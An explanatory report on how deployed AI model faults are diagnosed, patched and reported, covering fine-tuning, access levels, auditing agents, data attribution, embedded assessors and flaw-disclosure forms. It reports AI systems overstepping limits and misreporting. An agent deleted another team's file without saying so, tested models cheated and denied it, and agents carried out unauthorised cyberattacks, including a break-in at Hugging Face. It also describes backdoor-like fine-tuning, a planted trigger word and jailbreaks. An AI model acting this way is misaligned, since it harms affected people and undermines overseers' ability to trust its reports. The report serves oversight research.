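# Who can diagnose and patch a deployed AI model's misbehavior besides its original developer

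## What can be changed in a model after release, and by whom

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one fragment of a word at a time. Chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service agents run on such models. The organisation that trains and releases a model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is its developer, and an organisation that puts someone else's model into its own product is a deployer. Released models sometimes misbehave by giving harmful advice, agreeing with users who are wrong, or refusing harmless requests. A patch is any change after release that corrects a specific fault, and who can make one varies from case to case.

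Who can change a released model, and how, depends largely on whether the developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers can use the model only through a service. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, and many people do. A model made by altering another model's weights is called a derivative. The revised text of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites an August 2026 count by Hugging Face, a public repository for models, of more than 150,000 published derivatives of the Qwen models alone.

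### The parts of a deployed system

When a user sends a message, a computer turns the text into numbers, multiplies them by many layers of weights, and calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Ordinary use does not change the weights.

A deployed AI system has several parts besides the model's weights, and most of them are easier to change. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) treats anything the model's creator intends others to modify as separate from the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post about its published rules for model behaviour, also distinguishes the model from the system people use, which includes memory, monitoring and policy enforcement as well.

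The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the deployer, meaning whoever runs the service, places before every conversation. Editing it takes minutes, but the change affects only the product that uses that prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company periodically updates the prompt in its own Claude apps, and that these updates do not apply to customers whose software calls Claude directly. If Anthropic corrected a fault this way, a bank calling the same model directly would not get the fix. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by authority, so a deployer's prompt can override defaults such as tone but not the company's hard safety rules.

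A filter is a separate program that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. Deployers can buy filters ready-made. For example, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a set called *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* that works with many models, including ones that run outside Amazon's cloud. Filters are optional in practice for open-weight models, because anyone who runs the weights can trivially switch them off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

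Many systems also give the model tools, such as a search engine or a customer database, and permission to use them in certain ways. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that these tools and permissions often determine whether harm is possible. A model can generate a command to delete a record, but the command runs only if people have given the model permission to delete records. Revoking that permission blocks the deletion even if the model still generates the command, while changing the prompt can't guarantee that the deletion won't happen.

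Developers also issue successive versions of a model under one name, and customers switch at different times. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, lets customers update automatically when a new default version appears, update only when their current version retires, or opt out of updates, in which case the service stops working at retirement. Two businesses that both say they use GPT-4o may therefore be running different weights, and an investigator can end up examining the wrong model if a complaint leaves out the version.

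A fault can also arise from the way a system's components interact. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) give the hypothetical example of an employee who tells a workplace mental-health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the combined messages as a crisis, a language model writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the employer receives a formal report about a moment of ordinary stress. Each component may have worked as intended. The example doesn't show how common such failures are, but it shows why testing the model alone can miss them.

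### Why there is no faulty line to correct

Developers build a model's behaviour in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, and so picks up language, facts and the ways many kinds of people talk. In post-training, the developer adjusts how the model responds as an assistant, making knowledgeable and helpful replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes the result as "grown" rather than programmed. Refusals come from post-training. A model trained on enough dangerous requests paired with polite refusals becomes likely to refuse similar requests, including ones that were not among the training examples.

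A model's manner works the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on post-training, contrasts asking for a personality in a prompt with character training, which builds one into the weights. Either way, the weights contain no written rule about refusing or being friendly that an engineer could open and edit.

Boyd Kane's essay *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* contrasts AI models with ordinary software, where a programmer can read the code, find the mistake and correct it for good. A model's bad behaviour usually comes from the combined effect of large amounts of training data. One popular dataset, FineWeb, contains about 11.25 trillion words, which would take a person over 85,000 years to read. Developers therefore tend to retrain with more or better-chosen data, and afterwards they know only that the fault is gone for the prompts they tried. Kane puts the point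 strongly, but grants that researchers partly understand what happens inside models. The argument applies only to the weights. Someone with access can still find and fix a misleading sentence in a system prompt or an error in a reference document by reading and editing the text.

OpenAI acknowledges that its released models depart from its own rules, and gives several reasons. Training may lag behind the latest rules or teach something unintended. In real use, models encounter situations that training did not cover. A model may also have produced the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then misbehave in new situations.

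The main way to change learned behaviour is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. For each example, the computer measures how unlikely the model is to give the desired answer, then shifts the weights slightly to make that answer more likely. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, leaves them unchanged and trains an adapter, a small add-on set of weights that an operator can attach or remove. Suppose one layer of the model is a table *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. The adapter adds a correction *BA*, where *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096, so the layer computes with *W* + *BA*. Together, *B* and *A* hold 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as *W*. According to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, low-rank adaptation needs less training data, while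 full fine-tuning has the higher potential quality. Both methods may also change behaviour that the operator meant to leave alone.

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model without having its weights. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains and runs an altered copy. On Amazon's platform this copy is private to the customer, according to AWS's *Design AI responsibly with built-in safety and guardrails*, so a repair made there does not reach other customers. The seller can also withdraw the service. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing ones on 6 January 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page. Google's *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* still explains how to fine-tune Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in May 2026 Microsoft announced fine-tuning of OpenAI's GPT-5 for approved customers.

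### Who holds which power

Besides the developer and the deployer, four other actors matter. A cloud host sells access to models that it runs on its own machines. A model repository, such as Hugging Face, stores and distributes published weights. Independent researchers test models from outside, and users talk to them. One organisation often plays several roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot.

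The table shows what each actor can usually do. In each cell, the entry before the slash applies to a closed model and the one after it to an open-weight model that the actor has obtained. "Own" means the actor can act only in the service, copy, listing or conversations it controls. "Limited" means the actor can act only as far as the developer or host permits or publishes.

| Actor | Read outputs | Read internals | See training data | Change the prompt | Add filters | Fine-tune | Replace the weights | Withdraw the model |
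|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | own / own | yes / yes | yes / yes | own / own | own / own | yes / own | yes / own | yes / own |
| Cloud host | limited / limited | limited / own | no / limited | no / own | own / own | limited / own | limited / own | own / own |
| Deployer | own / own | no / own | no / limited | own / own | own / own | limited / own | limited / own | own / own |
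| Repository | – / no | – / own | – / limited | – / no | – / no | – / no | – / no | – / own |
| Researcher | own / own | limited / own | no / limited | own / own | own / own | limited / own | no / own | no / no |
| User | own / own | no / own | no / limited | limited / own | no / own | no / own | no / own | no / no |

A researcher or ordinary user who downloads a model's weights can do nearly everything to that copy that the developer can, and the developer cannot recall it. Buytaert says that open weights "unbundle" control in this way. However, developers who publish the weights do not always publish the training data, and a person who uses an open-weight model through someone else's app is no better able to change it than the user of a closed model.

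The developer of a closed model may be unable to see how it behaves when it runs on a cloud host. Developers have no access to the accounts in which Amazon runs their models, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. For some models, Amazon keeps certain conversations for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and it can suspend a customer who breaks the rules, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that Amazon does not share the retained conversations with the developer. The company best able to change the weights may therefore have no record of the conversation that went wrong unless the deployer or the user sends it one.

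### Finding, changing and delivering

Repairing a deployed model requires someone to notice the fault and trace it to a part of the system, someone to change the behaviour, and someone to deliver the change to everyone affected.

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a customer-service assistant on a closed model rented through a cloud host. A customer with a cold asks whether they can take the chain's flu powder with paracetamol tablets. The assistant says yes, although the powder also contains paracetamol and the combined dose could damage the liver.

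The customer has no reason to doubt the answer, but a pharmacist who hears about it does, and the chain can look up the conversation. It can check whether the product leaflet supplied to the model left out an ingredient, or whether the system prompt discouraged warnings. If the bad advice persists after both are corrected, the chain may suspect the weights, which it cannot inspect. The developer can inspect them but has not seen the conversation, and a researcher who tests the model without the chain's prompt and leaflets may never reproduce the answer. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the dispute that can follow, in which the deployer blames the model, the developer blames the way the deployer integrated it, and poor records make it hard to tell who is right.

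The chain doesn't have to wait for that to end. It can switch the assistant off the same evening, which stops the harm but doesn't correct its cause. Hopkins and colleagues call this "recourse" and use "repair" only for correcting the cause. The chain can also instruct the assistant to pass every question about doses to a pharmacist, or add a filter that blocks answers about doses. These measures may work well enough in the chain's own shops, but the tendency to misbehave stays in the model's weights, and only the developer can retrain the original.

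A deployer may also be unable to undo a developer's change. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally. It treats each component *v* as the result of an operation *h* that *v*'s owner applies to the components *v* builds on. Control is dispersed at *v* when the owners of those earlier components could change them so that no *h* available to the owner of *v* would restore *v*'s old behaviour. In the pharmacy's case, a new version of the model might answer dosage questions so readily that no system prompt would restore the former caution. The definition does not establish how often this happens.

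Who makes a fix also determines whom it reaches. The pharmacy's new instruction immediately protects its own customers, but not those of a rival chain using the same model. The developer can reach both chains by releasing a corrected version or by returning customers to an earlier one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. However, a rival that has opted out of updates will stay on the faulty version until that version is retired.

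If the chain had chosen an open-weight model, an independent researcher could have found the fault in the weights, trained an adapter to correct it and published the adapter in a repository without anyone's permission. But the pharmacy's copy would have kept giving the same advice until someone at the chain heard of the adapter, tested it and installed it. The researcher would also have had no list of the other businesses using the model, and so no way to notify them all directly.

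## What outsiders can diagnose at each level of access

Anyone who can use a model can notice misbehavior and, with enough testing, measure how often it happens. Suppose a pharmacist hears that their chain's AI assistant gave dangerous advice about paracetamol. To measure how often it does this, someone has to ask it many similar questions and count the bad answers. To find the cause, someone has to identify the part of the system that produces those answers, ideally by changing that part and checking whether the answers improve. This usually also requires access to the examples used to fine-tune the model, its weights, or the developer's records.

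### Outputs only

Most outsiders have black-box access, meaning they see only a model's inputs and outputs. Users are the largest group, and they come across many faults without looking for them. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. It lists 3,607 incidents, including 622 in which an agent did something destructive, and rates 121 as severe. According to the site, these reports are unverified. The collection also doesn't count sessions in which nothing went wrong, so it can't show how often agents misbehave.

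To measure how often a model misbehaves, a tester needs a fixed set of tasks and a record of every run. The security startup Gray Swan publishes such measurements in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which it launched in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 model releases. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

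A deployer can use these figures to choose between models, but not to learn why Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats so much more than Gemini 4 Neon. The figures also apply to Gray Swan's scenarios rather than to the deployer's own product. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, which makes the scores harder to inflate but prevents other outsiders from rerunning the test.

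Finding rare faults takes far more testing. If a fault appears in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a fault affects one conversation in 10,000, 1,000 tests will miss it about 90% of the time, and a tester needs roughly 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Gray Swan gets more tests by running public competitions in red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave. In its November 2026 competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against the most resistant model to 11.4% against the least resistant.

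Asking a model to explain its own misbehavior is an unreliable way to diagnose it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

Black-box testers also have trouble separating a model's behaviour from the effect of the filters around it. If a harmful action never happens, the model may not have attempted it, or a filter may have blocked it. AISI can sometimes tell which happened because developers give it access that ordinary customers lack. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested the model in simulated cybersecurity exercises with its cyber filters switched off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the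 model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. An engineer deciding whether to retrain the model needs this kind of evidence of what it attempts without those filters. Because the filters were off, the result doesn't show how often an attack would get past them in the released service.

### A decline with three causes

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirms that it had, and traces the complaints to three separate changes:

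- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, because long pauses were making the program look frozen.
- On 26 March, it released a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so the model carried on without a record of why it had taken its earlier steps.
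- On 16 April, it added a system-prompt instruction to keep answers short, which lowered the quality of the code in combination with other prompt changes.

Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April. Users had correctly noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools, but they had little chance of working out the causes. Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so the combined complaints looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic had announced the lower reasoning setting inside the product, but outsiders could not see the bug.

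Even Anthropic's staff found the diagnosis hard. At first they could not reproduce the problems by using the product or running their tests, and they needed more than a week to find the cause of the bug. They traced the damage from the prompt by removing individual lines and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Later, they had two Claude models review the faulty code change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had the surrounding code as well, while Opus 4.6 did not.

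An outsider might still have narrowed down the cause. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API that other companies' software uses to call Claude directly. A programmer who sent the same task through one of these products and through the API, with matching settings, might have found that only the product's answers had gotten worse. That would have suggested that the problem was in the software around the model, not in its weights. Anthropic says the repairs were possible because users sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

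### A fine-tuned model, its original and the tuning data

A deployer that has fine-tuned a model can question it, inspect the training examples, and compare the tuned model with the original. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an automated auditor that does all three. They designed it for companies that sell fine-tuning and need to catch customers who secretly train models to misbehave.

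The auditor was tested on 13 fine-tuned versions of OpenAI models, eight of them malicious and five with ordinary purposes. A basic content filter on the training examples could not detect the malicious models. Several of these also looked fairly safe in standard tests because they misbehaved only under particular conditions.

The auditor is an existing model, Claude Sonnet 4, with a set of tools and no special training. It usually begins by reading some of the training examples. It can also request a summary of the whole set, which other models compile piece by piece so that a few bad examples among thousands don't go unread. It then forms a hypothesis about what the tuning may have taught, asks the original and tuned models the same questions, and compares their answers. It can also run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, unchanged or adapted to the hypothesis, for example by adding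 a phrase that recurs in the training data. In one example, a tuned model answered 4% of the standard requests harmfully, and 57% after the auditor adapted the test.

After about 20 turns, the auditor gives a risk score from 0 to 10 and explains its reasons. Its instructions define 0–2 as consistently appropriate behaviour, 5–6 as some concerning answers in specific contexts, and 9–10 as severe and systematic failure. The auditor must also consider whether harmful answers are specific enough to be useful and whether the misbehaviour stays within one subject.

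Whoever runs the audit decides which score raises an alarm. Egler and colleagues audited each model 20 times. With the full set of tools and an alarm at scores of 9 or above, the auditor flagged the model in 56.2% of the 160 audits of malicious models and 1% of the 100 audits of harmless ones. The table shows how the detection rate varied with what the auditor could use.

| What the auditor could use | Malicious models detected at a 1% false-alarm rate |
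|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| The standard test | 19.4% |
| Training examples | 23.1% |
| Questions, examples and the standard test | 35.6% |
| Questions, examples and an adaptable test | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

Asking the model questions was almost useless on its own, because the auditor did not know what to ask about until it saw the training examples. Those examples also made the model's outputs informative. But more tools did not always help. The detection rate was only 4.2% when the auditor had every tool except the ability to run its own code.

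Such swings happen partly because a few audits of harmless models can move the alarm threshold a long way. With all tools, the detection rate falls from 56.2% to 6.2% if the threshold must be high enough to avoid any false alarms. Egler and colleagues got steadier results by running ten audits of each model and having another agent review them. With only questions and training examples, this method caught 49.4% of the malicious models with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit.

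Some of the "false" alarms pointed to real faults. In one harmless project, a model trained on text in Kashmiri, a language with little training material, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. Flagging that project is a mistake for a company screening out malicious customers, but a deployer that tuned the model in good faith would want to know about the fault. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that such subtle, accidental damage remains hard to classify.

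The method doesn't require the weights, so a deployer could use it on a model tuned through a developer's service. But it relies on the original model being sound. If the pharmacy chain's assistant had inherited its bad advice from the original model, comparing the two versions might show no difference.

### Full weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access, meaning they can examine its weights and internal activity as well as its answers. They can look for the internal patterns that accompany a behaviour.

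Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did this for refusals in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of simpler patterns called features. Many features become active in response to a recognisable subject. The researchers kept 75 that responded differently to harmful and harmless requests, and fitted a formula that predicts from them how strongly the model leans towards refusing:

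*W* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *λI*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*Y*

Here *X* records how active each feature was for each request, and *Y* is the logarithm of the probability that the model's answer begins with "I can't". *W* gives each feature a coefficient, which is positive if the feature goes with refusing and negative if it goes with answering. The number *λ* keeps these coefficients from becoming extreme, and *I* is the identity matrix.

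Features that responded to requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups, or to stereotype protected groups as inferior, had negative coefficients. Habibi and colleagues conclude that the model's safeguards have a systematic gap for such requests. This finding is more specific than a refusal rate, and it could help a repairer choose which examples to add to the training data.

The formula is only a rough guide. On a mix of harmful and harmless requests, its predictions of whether the model would refuse were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. It improved more on guessing when tested on harmful requests split evenly between refusals and answers, where it was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50%. Some coefficients are also misleading. One feature responded both to requests for conspiracy stories and to harmless requests for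 email subject lines, and the harmless requests pulled its coefficient towards answering.

The researchers also did not need the weights to learn that something was wrong. Any test of the model's outputs would have shown that it refused only 62.7% of harmful requests, and a tester who sorted the answers by subject might have found the same gap.

Access to the weights lets researchers intervene inside the model and observe the effect. To choose which layer to study, Habibi and colleagues added an internal pattern associated with refusal and checked whether the model then refused. At the layer they chose, the model refused 93.8% of the time. Someone with only black-box access can observe correlations but can't run this kind of experiment on the model's internal activity.

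### Training data and logs

Even a complete account of a model's internal activity wouldn't show which part of its training caused a behaviour. Data attribution estimates which training examples produced it. The most reliable method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour weakens, but doing this for every example would take far too much computation.

Researchers therefore use an approximation. For each training example *i*, they calculate the gradient *gᵢ*, a list of numbers that describes how the weights would have to shift to make that example's answer more likely. They calculate another gradient, *g_b*, for the behaviour under investigation. Then they multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results:

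score*ᵢ* = *gᵢ* · *g_b*

A high score means that training on the example would shift the weights in a direction that also makes the behaviour more likely.

Habibi and colleagues used a related method on 200 fine-tuning examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. For each example, they simulated one small training step and measured how it changed the coefficients in *W*. Retraining without the examples that mainly affected unintended features improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on the full set. The researchers could do this because they had assembled the examples themselves. An outsider trying to trace a fault to the developer's post-training usually doesn't have the training examples.

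Reinforcement learning makes the problem harder. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring system rewards some of them, and training adjusts the weights to make the rewarded ones more likely. Because the model produces these training examples during training, an outsider can't reconstruct them from a published dataset.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested whether attribution works in this setting by planting a behaviour with a known cause. Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to produce the nonsense word "QZXBT" when a prompt contained another nonsense word, "frobnitz". After a warm-up on ten examples, Nautiyal gave a bonus to some responses containing "QZXBT" during the first 200 of 1,000 training steps. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the bonus responses and retraining made the behaviour 35, 15 and 30 percentage points less common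 in three runs. Removing the same number of other responses made no difference, which indicates that the bonus responses caused the behaviour.

The usual attribution methods seemed to find the responses that had received the bonus, which made up about 9% of all responses but around 40% of those the methods ranked highest. Nautiyal then ranked the training steps by the size of their gradients, without any information about the behaviour. This did about as well, at 4.2 to 4.5 times the rate expected by chance.

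This happened because the weights changed only when responses to the same prompt earned different rewards, and the planted bonus created such differences. Large gradients therefore coincided with the bonus, whatever the responses contained. When Nautiyal looked only at steps in which the bonus was active and the weights had changed, every method performed about as well as random guessing. The methods had identified when the model was learning, but not which responses taught it the behaviour. They could hardly have singled out those responses, because all the responses in a step shared one gradient.

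Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each response and tested whether attribution could distinguish responses with the nonsense word from those without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. After a correction for fluency, the main method scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 in three training runs with identical settings. The 0.624 score fell to 0.526 when the model from that run generated a new set of responses. An investigator who did only one run could therefore have reported either success or failure.

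Gradients for the nonsense word alone were more consistent than those for the whole response, pointing in the expected direction in all three runs. The experiment used a small model and an artificial behaviour with a single concentrated cause, so real faults may be harder to trace. Nautiyal's training logs stored only coded fingerprints of the responses, not their text, so the analysis of individual responses had to use newly generated ones. A developer whose logs also lacked the text could not examine the original responses either.

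### Outsiders working inside the company

Few outsiders see a closed model's training data and logs. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting some as embedded assessors, who work inside the company but belong to independent organisations.

Apollo Research studies whether models deceive or undermine the people overseeing them. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, because testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late for some faults. By then, the model may already have caused harm inside the company. The paper adds that a model may recognise that it is being tested, and that many risks depend on procedures that a test of the model can't measure, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use. Its main example is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026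 by OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation. The behaviour arose long before the final version of the model existed, so a test of that version could not have caught it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had started receiving employee-like access. Anthropic supplies the six-person team with equipment and office space. METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

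These redactions can be substantial. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 on a separate question, how fast the company was improving its models. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on computing, benchmarks and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR said Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers could not check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

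OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They will investigate whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can elicit this behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo may also publish the limits placed on its work, so readers can learn what it could not examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception,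 manipulation and cheating.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

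Embedded assessors can come closer than any other outsider to tracing a closed model's fault to its training. But they and the companies describe their job as investigating, advising and publishing. The companies decide whether to retrain, restrict or withdraw a model. An assessor's main leverage is the prospect of publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include a period for the company to fix problems before assessors publish their findings.

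## How a flaw report reaches someone who can fix it

Embedded assessors can report a flaw directly to the company's staff. Other outsiders have to find someone to report it to, and many don't. According to Longpre (2025), in the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, users, journalists and researchers who find a flaw in an AI system usually tell nobody because they don't know where to report it, email a single company, or post it on social media before someone else can. None of these reliably reaches everyone who could act on the report.

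### How it works for software

Software security has a well-tried alternative called coordinated disclosure. Suppose a researcher discovers that a web shop's software lets any customer read other customers' orders. The researcher finds out who maintains the software and privately sends them the steps that produce the fault. The maintainer reproduces the fault and decides how urgent it is, which is called triage. The researcher keeps the flaw secret for an agreed period, the embargo, while the maintainer writes a fix. The maintainer then releases the fix with an advisory, a public notice listing the affected versions and what users should install. If several companies' products share the flaw, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can notify them all.

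*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says this practice took three decades to develop, and cites research showing that outside disclosure led companies to release patches much faster. Parts of the practice don't work for AI models.

The reporter often can't tell who maintains the faulty part. An AI pharmacy assistant's bad advice about paracetamol could come from a product leaflet, the system prompt or the weights, which different organisations control. Reproducing the fault is even harder. Unlike a web shop that consistently shows the wrong order, a model may answer the same question well nine times and badly the tenth. The company may also have changed the model since the reporter used it, without changing the version number users see.

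An embargo is harder to keep when rival models have the same flaw, because each company that has to be told could leak it. An advisory can't always name a safe version, because a new version may only make the flaw rarer. OpenAI (2025) publishes numbered entries in CVE, the public list of software vulnerabilities, but its policy covers technical security flaws that could compromise its systems, software or data, not problems like bad advice about painkillers.

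### Three proposals and a sample report

*Position: In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes three changes. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow rules of engagement on what testers may do. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. New infrastructure would pass each report to everyone affected. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel) describes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass on these reports.

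Longpre's group has since built a working form, FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. The table shows the form's main fields, filled in for a flaw in an invented model, Larch 2. When a user asks Larch 2 to rescale a recipe, it sometimes leaves the amount of salt unchanged.

| Field | Required? | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Yes | A home cook, with an email address |
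| System | Yes | Larch 2, November version, used through the developer's website |
| Date and time | Yes | 12 November 2026, 14:00 to 16:00 |
| Type of flaw | Yes | Wrong answer; no harm so far; no obvious malicious use |
| Description | Yes | Rescales every ingredient except salt |
| Impact | Yes | Bland or salty food |
| Steps to reproduce | No | In a new conversation, ask for one of 20 attached recipes for six people instead of four |
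| Frequency | No | 46 wrong answers in 200 attempts (23%) |
| Session identifiers | No | Links to the 200 conversations |
| Affected parties | No | Home cooks; two recipe apps built on Larch 2 |
| Location | No | Ireland |
| Policy violated | No | The developer's published rule that answers should be accurate |
| Evidence | No | Copies of the wrong answers |
| Publication | No | Not yet public; the reporter plans to publish in 30 days |

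The frequency matters most for a fault like this. If the model gets the salt wrong 23% of the time, an employee who tries the prompt once has a 77% chance of seeing a correct answer. The chance of seeing no errors in five independent attempts is 0.77⁵, or 27%. An employee who doesn't know the rate might reasonably close the report as impossible to reproduce. If the cook's 200 attempts were independent, the true rate is between about 18% and 29% with 95% confidence. The developer can compare this estimate with the rate after a fix.

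Longpre and Appel recommend including such a figure whenever the flaw is in a model's outputs. FLARE-AI makes both the figure and the steps to reproduce the flaw optional, because security researchers warned that a long list of required fields would discourage reporting. That is a sensible compromise for ordinary users, but many valid reports may still arrive without the evidence a developer needs.

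### Where a report can stall

The first obstacle to reporting a flaw is finding somewhere to send the report. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36% had no public reporting channel. Where channels exist, researchers may not know about them. Many of the AI researchers who spoke to the FLARE-AI team had never heard of the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic.

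Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems for FLARE-AI and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Developers told the team that they need to know the model, its version, the reporter's location and whether the reporter used a website, an API or another company's product. Of these details, most forms ask only for the model's name, so a developer may test the wrong version, find nothing and stop investigating.

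To report a flaw through FLARE-AI, a user first states whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which further questions appear. Reporters with abuse material are directed to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. Everyone else can download the finished report or send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. Longpre and colleagues have tried prototypes with security researchers, who reported real flaws they had found earlier. The team has not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

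When a report arrives, the company decides whether to accept that kind of report. Most of the policies in Piao and colleagues' sample don't mention AI faults, and the 48 that do mostly accept reports of faults that resemble ordinary security holes. All nine policies that mention unauthorised access to data accept reports of it. For jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, three policies accept reports and eight exclude them. For hallucinations, in which a model makes up facts, one accepts reports and six exclude them. For harmful or insecure output, ten accept reports and twelve exclude them.

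The companies' reasons follow from how models work. Meta excludes some faults because testers can't reproduce them consistently, and OpenAI excludes some because it can't fix them directly. Google argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing every jailbreak may be impossible. These are fair reasons not to pay for each bad answer as if it were a separate software bug, but weaker reasons not to collect the reports, since many reports together can reveal a rare fault.

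### What developers pay for in late 2026

In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Several bug bounty programmes now offer such payments, but they cover a narrow range of faults.

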